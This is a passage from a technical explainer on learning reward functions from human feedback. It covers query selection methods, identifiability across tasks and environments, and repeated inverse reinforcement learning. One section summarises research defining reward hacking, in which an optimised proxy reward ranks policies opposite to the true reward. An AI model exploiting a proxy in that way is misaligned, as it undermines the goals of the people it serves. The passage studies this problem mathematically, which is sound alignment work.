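How many of each food a plan collects also matters. On a longer trip, plan A might collect three apples where plan B collects one piece of corn. The difference between the plans is then three times the apple's rating minus the corn's. The robot is equally unsure of both ratings, each with a variance of 9, so the difference has a variance of 9 × 9 + 9 = 90. Asking about the apple would reduce this to 9, while asking about the corn would reduce it only to 81.

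Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions to identify the best policy, but rejected this for two reasons. The learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy, which is generally intractable. It would also use questions on choices that hardly matter. Suppose a robot has to plan two trips, each with two possible routes. On the first trip, its estimate of the gap in return between the routes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so each route is equally likely to be better. On the second, the estimate has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so the favoured route has an 84 per cent chance of being better. A learner trying to identify the best route would ask about the first trip, even though choosing without asking loses only 0.004 on average. A learner trying to find the difference in return would ask about the second trip, where choosing the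 favoured route loses 0.42 on average.

Uncertainty about how much two policies differ can be irrelevant to choosing between them. If one policy is better than another by about 100, give or take 10, learning the exact gap would not change which one to choose. IDRL relies on its first step to avoid asking about such pairs. The worse policy would be best under hardly any reward function that the learner might draw, so it is unlikely to become a candidate.

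The same example suggests an advantage of information gain over valuing one question at a time. When the apple was worth between 0 and 6 and the corn between 4 and 10, neither rating alone could change the plan. Each would still reduce the uncertainty about the difference between the two values, so a learner using information gain would have a reason to ask for both ratings as long as both plans remained candidates.

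### Better policies without a more accurate reward

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with a computer program in place of a person. In their Corridor tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward and stop at a goal. The program rates short clips of movement using a true reward that the learner cannot see. This was the regret of the trained policy after 20 ratings:

| How the learner chose its questions | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
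|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Largest expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, updating the candidate policies 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updating them 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updating them once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, while with IDRL the learner began with clips near the robot's starting position and asked about places further along as its policy learned to move.

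The reward IDRL learned produced much better policies, but it was not necessarily more accurate overall. Lindner and colleagues measured the angle between the learned and true reward weights, and IDRL had no consistent advantage on that measure. This experiment directly supports the claim that a learner can do well on a known task without identifying the whole reward.

IDRL's advantage varied by task. In a simple driving simulator, it was only slightly better than choosing questions to gain information about the reward. Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks and tested it on eight standard simulated control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons of clips. It learned good policies faster on average. It was clearly better than the alternatives on a hopping task and about equal on a walking task, but worse than choosing questions at random on a running task. Some of this variation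 may come from the clips available for comparison, since IDRL also drew clips from its candidate policies. In the swimming task, it did better without those extra clips.

IDRL also needs much more computing time because it has to train the candidate policies. In the Corridor tasks it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. Updating the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but increased regret. The neural-network version took about 80 hours instead of 20. The extra computation is worthwhile if each answer requires a scarce expert, but not if a person can easily rate hundreds more clips in the meantime. Lindner and colleagues recommend IDRL only where saving queries matters more than saving computation.

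### Asking about the costliest mistakes

A year earlier, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, had also chosen questions by their effect on behaviour. Their robot draws possible reward functions and finds the best path for each. It then shows the person two of these paths, choosing the pair for which a mistake would be most costly. For reward functions r1 and r2, with best paths P1 and P2, the score is

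P(r1) · P(r2) · [loss from P2 if r1 is true + loss from P1 if r2 is true]

The first two factors are the probabilities of the reward functions given the answers so far. Wilde and colleagues measure the loss as a ratio of costs, but differences are easier to follow. Suppose paths A and B each lose 8 if the other's reward function is true, while paths C and D each lose 1. If all four reward functions are equally likely, the robot asks about A and B. If the reward functions for A and B each have a probability of 0.02 and those for C and D each have 0.1, the scores are 0.0064 for A and B and 0.02 for C and D, so the robot asks about C and D.

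The tests compared this rule with one that chose questions to gain the most information about the reward function's weights. In a driving task with four features, the information rule gave more accurate weights, but both rules led to equally good driving after ten questions. The rules differed more in a task with 19 weights, where a mobile robot had to cross an area with 18 zones that people wanted it to use or avoid. Neither rule gave accurate weights, but the regret rule led to the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the information rule still led to substantial errors on average after eight.

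Paths that differ greatly in cost are also easier for people to tell apart. In the driving task, the simulated person chose the better path 94 per cent of the time with the regret rule and 84 per cent with the information rule. In the mobile-robot task, both figures were 99 per cent.

The regret rule works only with comparisons of complete paths, and the robot must be able to find the best path for any reward function. IDRL also needs approximately optimal policies, but its queries can cover a single state or a short clip, which may be easier to judge than a long path.

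Risk-aware methods, which focus on the worst few per cent of cases, lie between average loss and maximum regret. Wilde and colleagues cite work from 2018 by Brown, Cui and Niekum on risk-aware active inverse reinforcement learning, which used a similar measure of error. Suppose a robot can settle one of three doubts with a single question:

| Doubt | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Average loss | Average over the worst 5% of cases | Largest loss |
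|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 5% | 15 | 0.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Third | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 100 |

A rule based on the value of information selects a question about the first doubt, one based on the worst 5 per cent of cases selects a question about the second, and one based on the largest possible loss selects a question about the third. The most relevant part of the reward therefore depends on both the task and how much risk people will accept.

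### When the reward is for somewhere else

Queries limited to what one task requires may provide little information that is useful for another. Lindner and colleagues suggest that future versions of IDRL could search for rewards that lead to good policies across a distribution of environments.

Wilde and colleagues tested how well success in one situation predicts success in another. They generated 40 possible users of a self-driving car and 200 estimates of each user's reward function, then changed the starting position of the other car on the road. The loss with the original starting position had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss with the new ones, while the error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. When they added more features to the driving task, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. So the behaviour a learned reward produced in just one situation predicted its performance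 elsewhere better than the error in its weights did.

In the mobile-robot task, neither measure predicted performance on a new route. Speed and distance from other cars matter on every road, but the penalty for entering a particular zone matters only on routes that might pass through it. A robot that learns the best path between two points may learn nothing about zones on the other side of the building, just as the food robot learned nothing about the pear.

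In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) have the designer specify what the learned reward is for. The designer chooses a function f(r, r′) that measures how well two reward functions agree in the respect that matters, such as whether they rank the same trajectories in the same order. The designer also chooses where to measure the agreement, so a learner can ask questions in one domain and aim for a reward that works in another.

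If the true reward were known, the learner could look for rewards that agree with it. Since it isn't, Ellis and colleagues look for questions that would make the remaining candidates agree with one another. For a query Q with possible answers a, the score is

score(Q) = Σ over a of E[P(a | Q, r) · P(a | Q, r′) · f(r, r′)] / E[P(a | Q, r)]

Here r and r′ are independent draws from the learner's current distribution. The two probabilities in the numerator give more weight to pairs of rewards that would both produce the answer a. The denominator is the overall probability of that answer. A query therefore scores well if, whatever the person answers, the rewards that fit the answer mostly agree. The learner can use the same draws to score every possible query, which takes much less computation than drawing new rewards for each possible answer.

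For the food robot, suppose four lists of ratings are equally likely:

| Candidate | Apple | Corn | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Let f be 0 if two lists lead to the same plan and −1 if they lead to different plans. On the original map, where the robot chooses between the apple and the corn, asking which of these is better scores 0, because each answer leaves two lists that lead to the same plan. Asking whether the pear is worth more than 5 scores −0.5, no better than asking nothing, because half of the remaining pairs still lead to different plans. Both questions rule out two of the four lists, so a learner seeking information about the reward would rate them equally.

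Now suppose the robot will work on the map with a gap in the wall, where it chooses between the pear and the corn. The two questions swap scores. The pear question now scores 0, since a pear worth 6 beats the corn in every list and a pear worth 1 never does, and the question about the apple and the corn scores −0.5. The best question has changed, even though the person's tastes and the available questions are the same, because it depends on where the robot will use the answer.

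Information gain about the reward is a special case of this framework, where f depends on how precisely the learner has identified the parameters. Like the prenatal-testing program, the method chooses one question at a time. Ellis and colleagues cite a guarantee that choosing this way achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible improvement if an extra question always helps less the more questions the person has already answered. But they acknowledge that common scoring rules in reward learning do not have this property. It fails in the example of the apple and the corn, where neither rating was useful until the robot had the other.

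### Three tests of transfer

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain about the reward in three settings. They used up to three measures of how well the learned reward agreed with the true reward in the new domain. The first was the probability that the learned reward gave to the answers the true reward predicted. The second was the EPIC distance between the two rewards. For the third, they calculated how likely a Boltzmann-rational person would be to choose each trajectory from a fixed list under each reward, then measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

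In the first setting, which was artificial, each trajectory had 15 numerical features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. Every feature followed a bell curve in the domain where the learner asked questions, but ten of them were always close to −1 or 1 in the domain where it would use the reward. Across 50 random true rewards, both versions tested did much better than information gain. Each version did best on the measure it was designed for, as one would expect if specifying how the reward will be used helps.

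In the second setting, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The learner asked about the movements of one model of arm, a Sawyer, but would use the reward on another, a Jaco. The true reward was higher the closer the arm was to a target position, which the learner had to work out. All three versions of the method did better than information gain on all three measures.

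In the third setting, the learner asked about Reddit comments from a veterinary advice forum, and the researchers tested its reward on comments from a philosophy forum. They described each comment by features such as its sentiment, reading difficulty and relevance to the original post. The targeted methods again did better than information gain, but the version based on predicting answers beat the version based on choice probabilities even on the choice-probability measure. Ellis and colleagues suspect that choosing one question at a time may be the cause, or that some measures may suit certain domains better than others.

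Ellis and colleagues used real Reddit comments but simulated the preferences. They generated 50 random sets of weights to represent different views of good writing, and a program answered the questions. About 95 per cent of its answers agreed with the weights, and its errors followed the Boltzmann formula that the learner assumed. A real reader might care whether a philosophical argument is sound, which none of the features measures. The tests therefore show that targeted questions help when the learner has the right model of the person, but not what happens when the model is wrong.

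Wilde and colleagues' tests were slightly harder in this respect. Their learner assumed that the person had an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, while the simulated person made more errors when the paths were similar. The method worked despite this mismatch. But these tests also used simulated people, and Wilde and colleagues called for a study with real ones.

The Reddit test also avoids the unknown constants that arise with language-model reward models, because the learner used the same weights for every post, even though it compared only comments on the same post.

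In principle, a developer of language models could use the same framework. For best-of-N sampling, f could measure whether two reward models give the highest score to the same answer in a set. For filtering training data, f would have to measure agreement across prompts, so the developer would also have to ask people to compare answers to different prompts.

The main technical obstacle is that the method needs a probability distribution over reward functions. Ellis and colleagues worked with small numbers of parameters and left large neural networks to future work. Lindner and colleagues' neural-network version keeps a distribution over only the final layer and treats the rest as fixed. This makes the calculation manageable, but the learner then can't represent uncertainty about the features learned by the earlier layers. If those layers ignore something people care about, the learner will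 assign no value to asking about it.

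## How the relevant part grows with the set of tasks

Whether part of a reward is relevant depends on the task set, the collection of environments and goals in which people will use the learned reward. For example, the pear's rating was irrelevant to the food robot until a gap opened in the wall. Two reward functions are interchangeable for a task set only if they are interchangeable in every task it contains. Adding a task can therefore distinguish two rewards that were interchangeable before, but it can't make rewards interchangeable if an existing task already distinguishes them. As the task set expands, the relevant part of the reward can only grow or stay the same.

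### Adding choices to the food example

The gap between two policies' returns is δ · r, where δ is the difference between their occupancies and r is the reward. Adding u to the reward leaves this gap unchanged exactly when δ · u = 0. With several tasks there are several differences δ, and a change to the reward leaves every gap unchanged only if it is at right angles to every δ. To compare policies exactly, a learner therefore needs to know the reward only along these differences.

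Choosing the better policy requires only the sign of δ · r. Each difference δ defines a flat boundary in the space of reward functions, with a different policy better on each side. The region on the correct side of every boundary contains exactly the rewards that lead to the right choice in every task, so the learner can use any of them.

The table shows how the relevant part of the reward grows as the food robot faces more kinds of choice. The true ratings are still cherry 8, apple 3, pear 6 and corn 5. The last column gives the number of possible rankings of the four foods, ignoring ties.

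| Choices in the task set | Independent gaps | Changes that leave every gap the same | Rankings that give the right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or corn | 1 | any change to cherry or pear; the same amount added to apple and corn | 12 of 24 |
| Also pear or cherry | 2 | the same amount added to apple and corn; the same amount added to pear and cherry | 6 of 24 |
| Any one food or any other | 3 | the same amount added to all four | 1 of 24 |
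| Also one food or two | 4 | none | 1 of 24, and only some of the ratings that have this ranking |

Suppose a learner rates the cherry at 4 and the pear at 2, both 4 too low. It still chooses correctly between the apple and the corn, and between the pear and the cherry. But if it must choose between the cherry and the corn, it takes the corn and loses 3 in reward.

If the learner rates all four foods 2.5 too low, it still chooses correctly between single foods. But it chooses wrongly between the pear and a bag that holds the apple and the corn. The bag is worth 8 and the pear 6, but the learner values the bag at 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 and the pear at 3.5, because the error counts twice for the bag.

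The number of independent gaps grows much more slowly than the number of tasks. Four foods allow six choices between single foods, but three gaps determine all six. With twenty foods, 19 gaps determine all 190 choices. However many tasks there are, the number of independent gaps can't exceed the number of foods unless a task introduces a new food. Amin and colleagues use a similar limit to bound the number of serious mistakes a learner can make over an unlimited sequence of tasks.

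New tasks can keep shrinking the region of acceptable rewards even after the full ranking is settled. Suppose the robot can have either the corn, worth 5, or a coin toss between the cherry and the apple, worth 5.5 on average. The coin toss is better, but a learner that rates the corn at 5.9 and everything else correctly takes the corn, even though its ranking is right. As long as the task set is finite and none of its choices is an exact tie, the region has some volume, so a learner can be slightly wrong about every rating and never choose badly. How wrong it can be depends on the closest choice it will face.

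### Every task that anyone could set

The largest task set contains every possible task. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider rewards that depend only on the state. They show that two such rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor, exactly when multiplying one reward by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare the remaining ambiguity to the choice between dollars and cents.

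A year later, with Nan Jiang, they considered a person whose reward θ applies in every task, while each task adds its own known reward R. The right behaviour in a task maximises θ + R. For a self-driving car, θ might cover courtesy towards other drivers, while R rewards the car for completing a parallel park.

Scale now matters because the car has to weigh courtesy against parking. Suppose that boxing in a neighbour's car carries a penalty of 2 under θ and parking earns a reward of 1 under R. The car should look for another space. If the learner has scaled θ down to a quarter of its true size, the penalty appears to be only 0.5, and the car boxes the neighbour in. Without R, dividing every reward by four would not have changed the car's choice.

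Amin and colleagues prove that two state rewards θ and θ′ have the same optimal policies in all such tasks if and only if they differ by a constant:

θ(s) − θ′(s) = c for every state s

The tasks share the same states, actions (at least two) and discount factor, but can have any dynamics, starting states and task reward.

Adding a constant c to every state's reward is harmless because every policy has the same total discounted time across all states, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. To prove the converse, Amin and colleagues take two rewards, θ and θ′, whose difference is not constant, and set the task reward to −θ′. An agent that uses θ′ then has a total reward of zero in every state and is indifferent between all policies. Under θ the total is θ − θ′, which must be lower in some state i than in some other state j. They then build an environment in which an agent in state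 i can either stay there forever or move to j and stay there forever. Staying in i is optimal under θ′ but not under θ.

The disagreement can be worse than a tie. If the task reward is −(θ + θ′)/2, the total is (θ − θ′)/2 under θ and (θ′ − θ)/2 under θ′. Each total is the negative of the other, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

This result is consistent with the food example, where a constant added to all four ratings did matter. The learner shifted the ratings of the foods but left the empty squares at zero. Empty squares also count as states, so its error was not constant across states. The error mattered because a robot that collects one food instead of two spends the rest of its time on empty squares. Amin and colleagues remove the leftover constant by fixing the reward of one reference state at 0, after which equivalent rewards are identical.

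So for this task set, the relevant part is the entire reward. But the result concerns exact agreement, and its proof relies on a task reward that almost perfectly cancels the learned reward. Few real tasks would include one. An approximately correct reward still guarantees low regret in every task. Suppose the learned reward minus the true reward is between −0.1 and 0.3 in every state. If returns are scaled so that the total discounted time is 1, the error can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, so the regret is at most 0.4 in any task, including the ones in the proof.

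### When the dynamics change

A learner that has identified the reward up to a constant can use it in any environment, but seeing only one environment is usually not enough to identify the reward that precisely. Skalse and colleagues prove how badly a learner that has seen only one environment can do when the dynamics change, for rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

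In the earlier beach example, sun and rain were equally likely, and the trip was worth 6 in sun and 4 in rain. Someone's decisions about whether to go reveal only the average of those two values. Now suppose the learner uses the reward it learned on a coast where sun is more likely.

| Reward for sun | Reward for rain | Average with a 50% chance of sun | Average with a 90% chance of sun |
|---|---|---|---|
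| 6 (true) | 4 (true) | 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 125 | −115 | 5 | 101 |
| −125 | 135 | 5 | −99 |

All four rows fit the original behaviour equally well. On the new coast, they make the trip look anything from wonderful to disastrous.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of a number for each state and action, some reward differs from the true one only by redistribution in the old environment and has the chosen numbers as its expected values in the new environment wherever the two environments' dynamics differ. The new reward has to satisfy just two equations for each action, one for its average under the old probabilities and one for its average under the new ones. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

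The theorem covers any feedback that can be calculated from a Q-function, including demonstrations by optimal or noisy people. Such feedback can't guarantee how well the learned reward will work under different dynamics, even when a robot moves from a simulator to a real environment that differs only slightly. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons of trajectories, because these can show that someone prefers a sunny trip to a rainy one.

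For small changes, the theorem also relies on very large rewards. If the chance of sun rises from 50 to 51 per cent, making the trip look worth 101 requires a reward of 4,805 for sun and −4,795 for rain. If the learner knows that both rewards are between 0 and 10, the average on the new coast must be between 4.9 and 5.1, and the true figure is 5.02. With a 90 per cent chance of sun, the average could be anywhere from 1 to 9 under the same limits. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore keeps the error small when the dynamics change slightly, but does little to reduce it when they change a lot.

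The result also requires rewards that can depend on the next state, since otherwise there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues point out that ignoring the next state can be a substantive assumption about what the person wants. For example, someone who goes to the beach for the sun values the trip more on a sunny coast than on a rainy one. A designer can capture this with a state reward by treating sunny and rainy beaches as separate states, but the learner then needs data about those states, which it may not have.

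### Comparing every policy in one environment

The relevant part of the reward can also grow without any new environment, if the learner has to compare more policies in the old one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study two reward functions, such as a true reward and a proxy that someone optimises in its place. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

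J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

The two rewards in an unhackable pair can still disagree in one respect, since one may rank two policies as equal where the other doesn't. One might therefore hope for a proxy that ignores some details but never steers the agent to a worse policy.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan the proxy ranks above another includes at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, worth 1, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

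Suppose the robot can now act at random. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans the attic half of the time and otherwise cleans nothing. Their true returns are 1 and 0.5, but the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives them 0 and 0.5. This proxy was safe with eight fixed plans, but it now ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no choice of proxy avoids this. If two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, and neither gives all the policies in the set the same return, then they rank those policies in the same order. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. The result also requires that the environment have finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, and that the agent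 be able to reach every state.

The proof relies on returns being linear in occupancy. Each reward has a direction in the space of occupancies in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some movement raises one return and lowers the other. An open set has room for a small step in any direction, so it contains two policies that the rewards rank oppositely. Rewards with the same direction give the same ranking.

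Restricting the learner to sensible policies doesn't help. For any ε above zero, the set of policies whose return is within ε of the best contains an open set. So does the set of policies that take one action at least 99 per cent of the time in every state.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, are different. One can turn the true reward gradually towards its opposite and stop as soon as two policies tie. The resulting reward no longer ranks one of those policies above the other, but it does not reverse the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a finite set always allows such a reward if at least two of its policies have different occupancies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' occupancies do not all lie on one line.

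A set of only two policies shows why the correction is necessary. If the true reward ranks policy B above policy A, a second reward can rank them the same way, reverse the order, or rank them equally. If it reverses the order, the pair of rewards is hackable, and if it ranks them equally, it doesn't distinguish between any policies in the set. With a third policy that isn't on the line through A and B, the second reward can rank one pair equally and still distinguish the third policy from both.

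*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the open-set result to agents that have the right reward but the wrong dynamics. If two models of the dynamics imply different rankings of the policies, and neither model makes all policies equally good, then some policy is better than another under one model and worse under the other. The size of these reversals is limited. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the two models' probabilities for the result of any action differ by at most δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). Then a policy cannot be better than another by more than about 100δ under one model and worse by more than about 100δ under the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 10,000δ.

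Skalse and colleagues call the definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts conflicts of any size, including those between policies that training would never produce. They say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing reward undervalues a policy that does. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

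The theorem describes what an agent must know to rank every policy in its environment. An agent that picks from a short list of plans can safely use a simplified reward, but an agent whose unpredictable training could produce any policy needs a reward that ranks all of them correctly. Even that ranking covers only one environment. It still allows reward to be redistributed among possible next states, so it does not guarantee a correct ranking when the transition probabilities change, for example with the weather.

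### How many environments a learner has to see

A change of environment exposes what a learner doesn't know, but also gives it a chance to learn. Suppose a person chooses noisily, with β = 1, between the beach and a day at home with a known reward of 5. On the first coast, the person goes to the beach 50 per cent of the time, which implies an average reward of 5 for the beach. On the sunnier coast, they go 69 per cent of the time, which implies an average of 5.8. The only rewards that fit both averages are 6 for sun and 4 for rain.

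The learner needs more data when the environments are more alike. If it knows the first average exactly but its estimate of the second is off by 0.01, its estimate of the reward for sun is off by 0.0125. If the chance of sun on the second coast were 51 per cent instead of 90, the same error would put the estimate off by 0.5. In principle any difference is enough, but with finite data a slight difference may be almost useless.

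Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what one environment leaves open when the demonstrator follows a maximum-entropy policy and the reward depends on the state and action. For every function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward fits the policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(S′)]

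Here λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and S′ is the next state. The behaviour gives no information about v, so one number per state remains free. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 numbers. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free.

The free part is a form of potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment if the reward can depend on the state the agent actually enters. When the reward depends only on the state and action, however, the last term is an average over next states under the original environment's transition probabilities. In an environment with different probabilities, the term no longer cancels, and the best policy can change.

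Cao and colleagues show that the reward becomes identifiable up to a constant if the learner sees the same person act with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Suppose a person who chooses noisily can take a known reward of 4 now or set out on a trip, with unknown rewards x for setting out and y for arriving one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the person's choices show that x + 0.5y = 5, which fits x = 0 and y = 10 but also x = 10 and y = −10. With a discount factor of 0.9, they show that x + 0.9y = 9. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4y = 4, so y is 10 and x is 0. In practice, it is probably easier to change a person's surroundings than how they discount the future.

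Two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, the demonstrator's policies in the two environments supply 60 numbers, and the learner needs only 39. The environments must differ in ways that keep the two policies from supplying the same information.

If the reward also depends on the next state, two environments are usually far too few. The same example then has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Potential shaping now leaves the policy unchanged in every environment, which removes 10 of them and leaves 390 to determine. Each policy still supplies at most 30, so the learner needs at least 390/30 = 13 environments. In the beach example, two coasts determine the rewards for sun and rain, but if there could also be fog, the learner would need a third coast with a different mixture of weather.

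*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but act in different environments. It gives conditions under which their behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant, including cases where the learner knows the dynamics only approximately. This requires at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, although a single expert is also enough if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts to it. Varied environments are common in robotics, where researchers already train agents with different amounts of friction or object masses.

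Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many experts there are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the reward is not identifiable when there are exogenous variables, which the agent's actions don't affect. Suppose a person enjoys sunny days but can do nothing about the weather where they live. Every policy gives them the same number of sunny days, so the enjoyment adds the same amount to every return and never affects a choice. A learner that doesn't know about the enjoyment therefore loses nothing until someone gives it a task in which it can change the weather or move the person to another coast.

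Amin and colleagues describe the same limit for a learner that is confined to one environment but can set any task reward. If a change to θ adds the same amount to every policy's return, no choice of task reward will reveal it. In every other direction, the learner can work out θ by adding known rewards and observing when the person's behaviour switches. Amin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the learned reward that is inversely proportional to how much the policies' occupancies vary in the direction where they vary least. If a person's options are all nearly alike, the learner therefore finds out little about their reward, even if it can offer any incentive.

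## Learning the reward as tasks arrive

The decision-relevant part of a reward grows with the set of tasks, and tasks arrive one at a time, so a learner could start work knowing little about the reward and learn more whenever a task requires it. Nobody would have to list in advance what will matter, as long as the learner can find out in time and without too much effort.

Amin and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical problem, which they call repeated inverse reinforcement learning. As in the previous section, the person has a lasting reward θ, and each task adds a known reward R. One of their examples is a working day, in which someone gets coffee, drives to work and deals with colleagues. Each activity has its own goal, but the person cares about their health, finances and the law throughout.

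### One correction at a time

Each round of the problem has four steps:

1. A task arrives. The learner knows the environment and R, but not θ.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The person compares it with the best policy under θ + R. If it loses no more than a small amount ε, the person accepts it.
4. If it loses more than ε, the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

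The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes, however many tasks arrive, even if an adversary chooses them. If the adversary repeated one task forever, the learner would find out almost nothing about θ, but it could copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake. An unfamiliar task is more likely to cause a mistake, but the learner then finds out something about θ from that mistake.

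In this version of the self-driving car example, the only unknown is a number for how much the person minds boxing in a neighbour's car. The learner starts with a range of −1 to 1 for this number, and the true value is −0.8. Driving on is worth 0, and ε is 0.1. The learner always uses the middle of the remaining range as its estimate.

| Reward for parking | Range for θ | Estimate | Estimated value of parking | True value of parking | Result |
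|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | parks, and the person corrects it |
| 0.6 | −1 to 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | parks, and the person corrects it |
| 0.78 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.03 | −0.02 | parks, but the loss is too small to count |

After two mistakes, the estimate is off by only 0.05, so the learner can never again lose more than 0.05 on this choice. The range for θ is still wide, from −1 to −0.5, but the learner no longer needs to narrow it.

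### Why the mistakes run out

With d unknown features, the range becomes a region in d dimensions. The learner encloses all the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and acts on the reward c at its centre. Suppose it makes a mistake, and let δ be the occupancies of the person's policy minus those of the learner's. The person's policy is better by more than ε under the true reward, but no better under the learner's estimate:

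(θ + R) · δ > ε

(c + R) · δ ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R:

(θ − c) · δ > ε

This places θ on a known side of a flat boundary through the centre, so the learner can discard the other half of the ellipsoid. It then finds the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining half, which gives it a new centre to act on. The new ellipsoid extends beyond that half, so its volume is more than half the old volume, but it is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume.

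The shrinking has to stop eventually. Returns here are averages over discounted time, so the occupancies of two policies differ by at most 2 in total. Any reward that a mistake rules out must therefore differ from θ by more than ε/2 on at least one feature, and the rewards closest to θ always survive. By comparing the volume at the start with the volume of this surviving region, Amin and colleagues obtain a limit of order d² log(d/ε):

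number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

They also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d. The adversary goes through the features one at a time, setting a task that depends on only that feature and choosing R so that the learner can do no better than guess at random. The table shows both results for ε = 0.1.

| Unknown features | Volume each mistake removes, at least | Mistakes, at most | Average mistakes an adversary can force on any learner, at least |
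|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.8% | about 100 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.4% | about 1,060 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.5% | about 121,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | about 14.3 million | 500 |

The limit does not depend on the number of tasks. A robot with ten unknown features could carry out a million tasks and make only about a thousand serious mistakes. At ten corrections a day, the person would finish correcting it within four months. At the same rate, correction could take 33 years with 100 features and almost 4,000 years with 1,000. Greater precision raises the limit much less than extra features do. With ten features, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it only to about 1,570.

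These are worst cases, and the gap between the last two columns means that better algorithms may exist. In the parking example, for instance, the first correction proved that θ was below −0.6, because the learner had lost more than 0.1 with a parking reward of 0.5. But the algorithm used the correction only to rule out values above 0.

### Few mistakes without knowing the reward

The limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the learner ever identifies θ. Amin and colleagues prove that once the learner could no longer make a mistake on any possible task, its estimate of θ is within ε of the true value on every feature. If the estimate were off by more than ε on some feature, an adversary could use the task reward to cancel the estimate, as in the earlier proof about all possible tasks, and then offer a choice that depended only on that feature.

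But a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't make this happen. A long period without corrections might mean the learner has identified θ, or only that recent tasks have been similar.

A learner that can choose its own tasks needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to learn the person's reward θ to within ε. It sets up an environment in which the person, in each state, can either stay forever or leave for a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known reward R(s) for staying in state s, and the person stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive. Suppose θ(s) is −0.8. The person leaves when the added reward is 0, 0.5 or 0.75 but stays when it is 0.875, so the learner can conclude that θ(s) is between −0.875 and −0.75. Four demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.1, and seven are enough for 0.01.

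The number of features does not appear in this result because each demonstration covers every state. With 100 states, four demonstrations contain 400 choices. That is still far fewer than 121,000 corrections, but the method requires a person who will act out any situation the learner designs. If the environment is fixed and the learner can set only R, the number of tasks again grows with d² log(d/ε).

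### What the guarantee assumes

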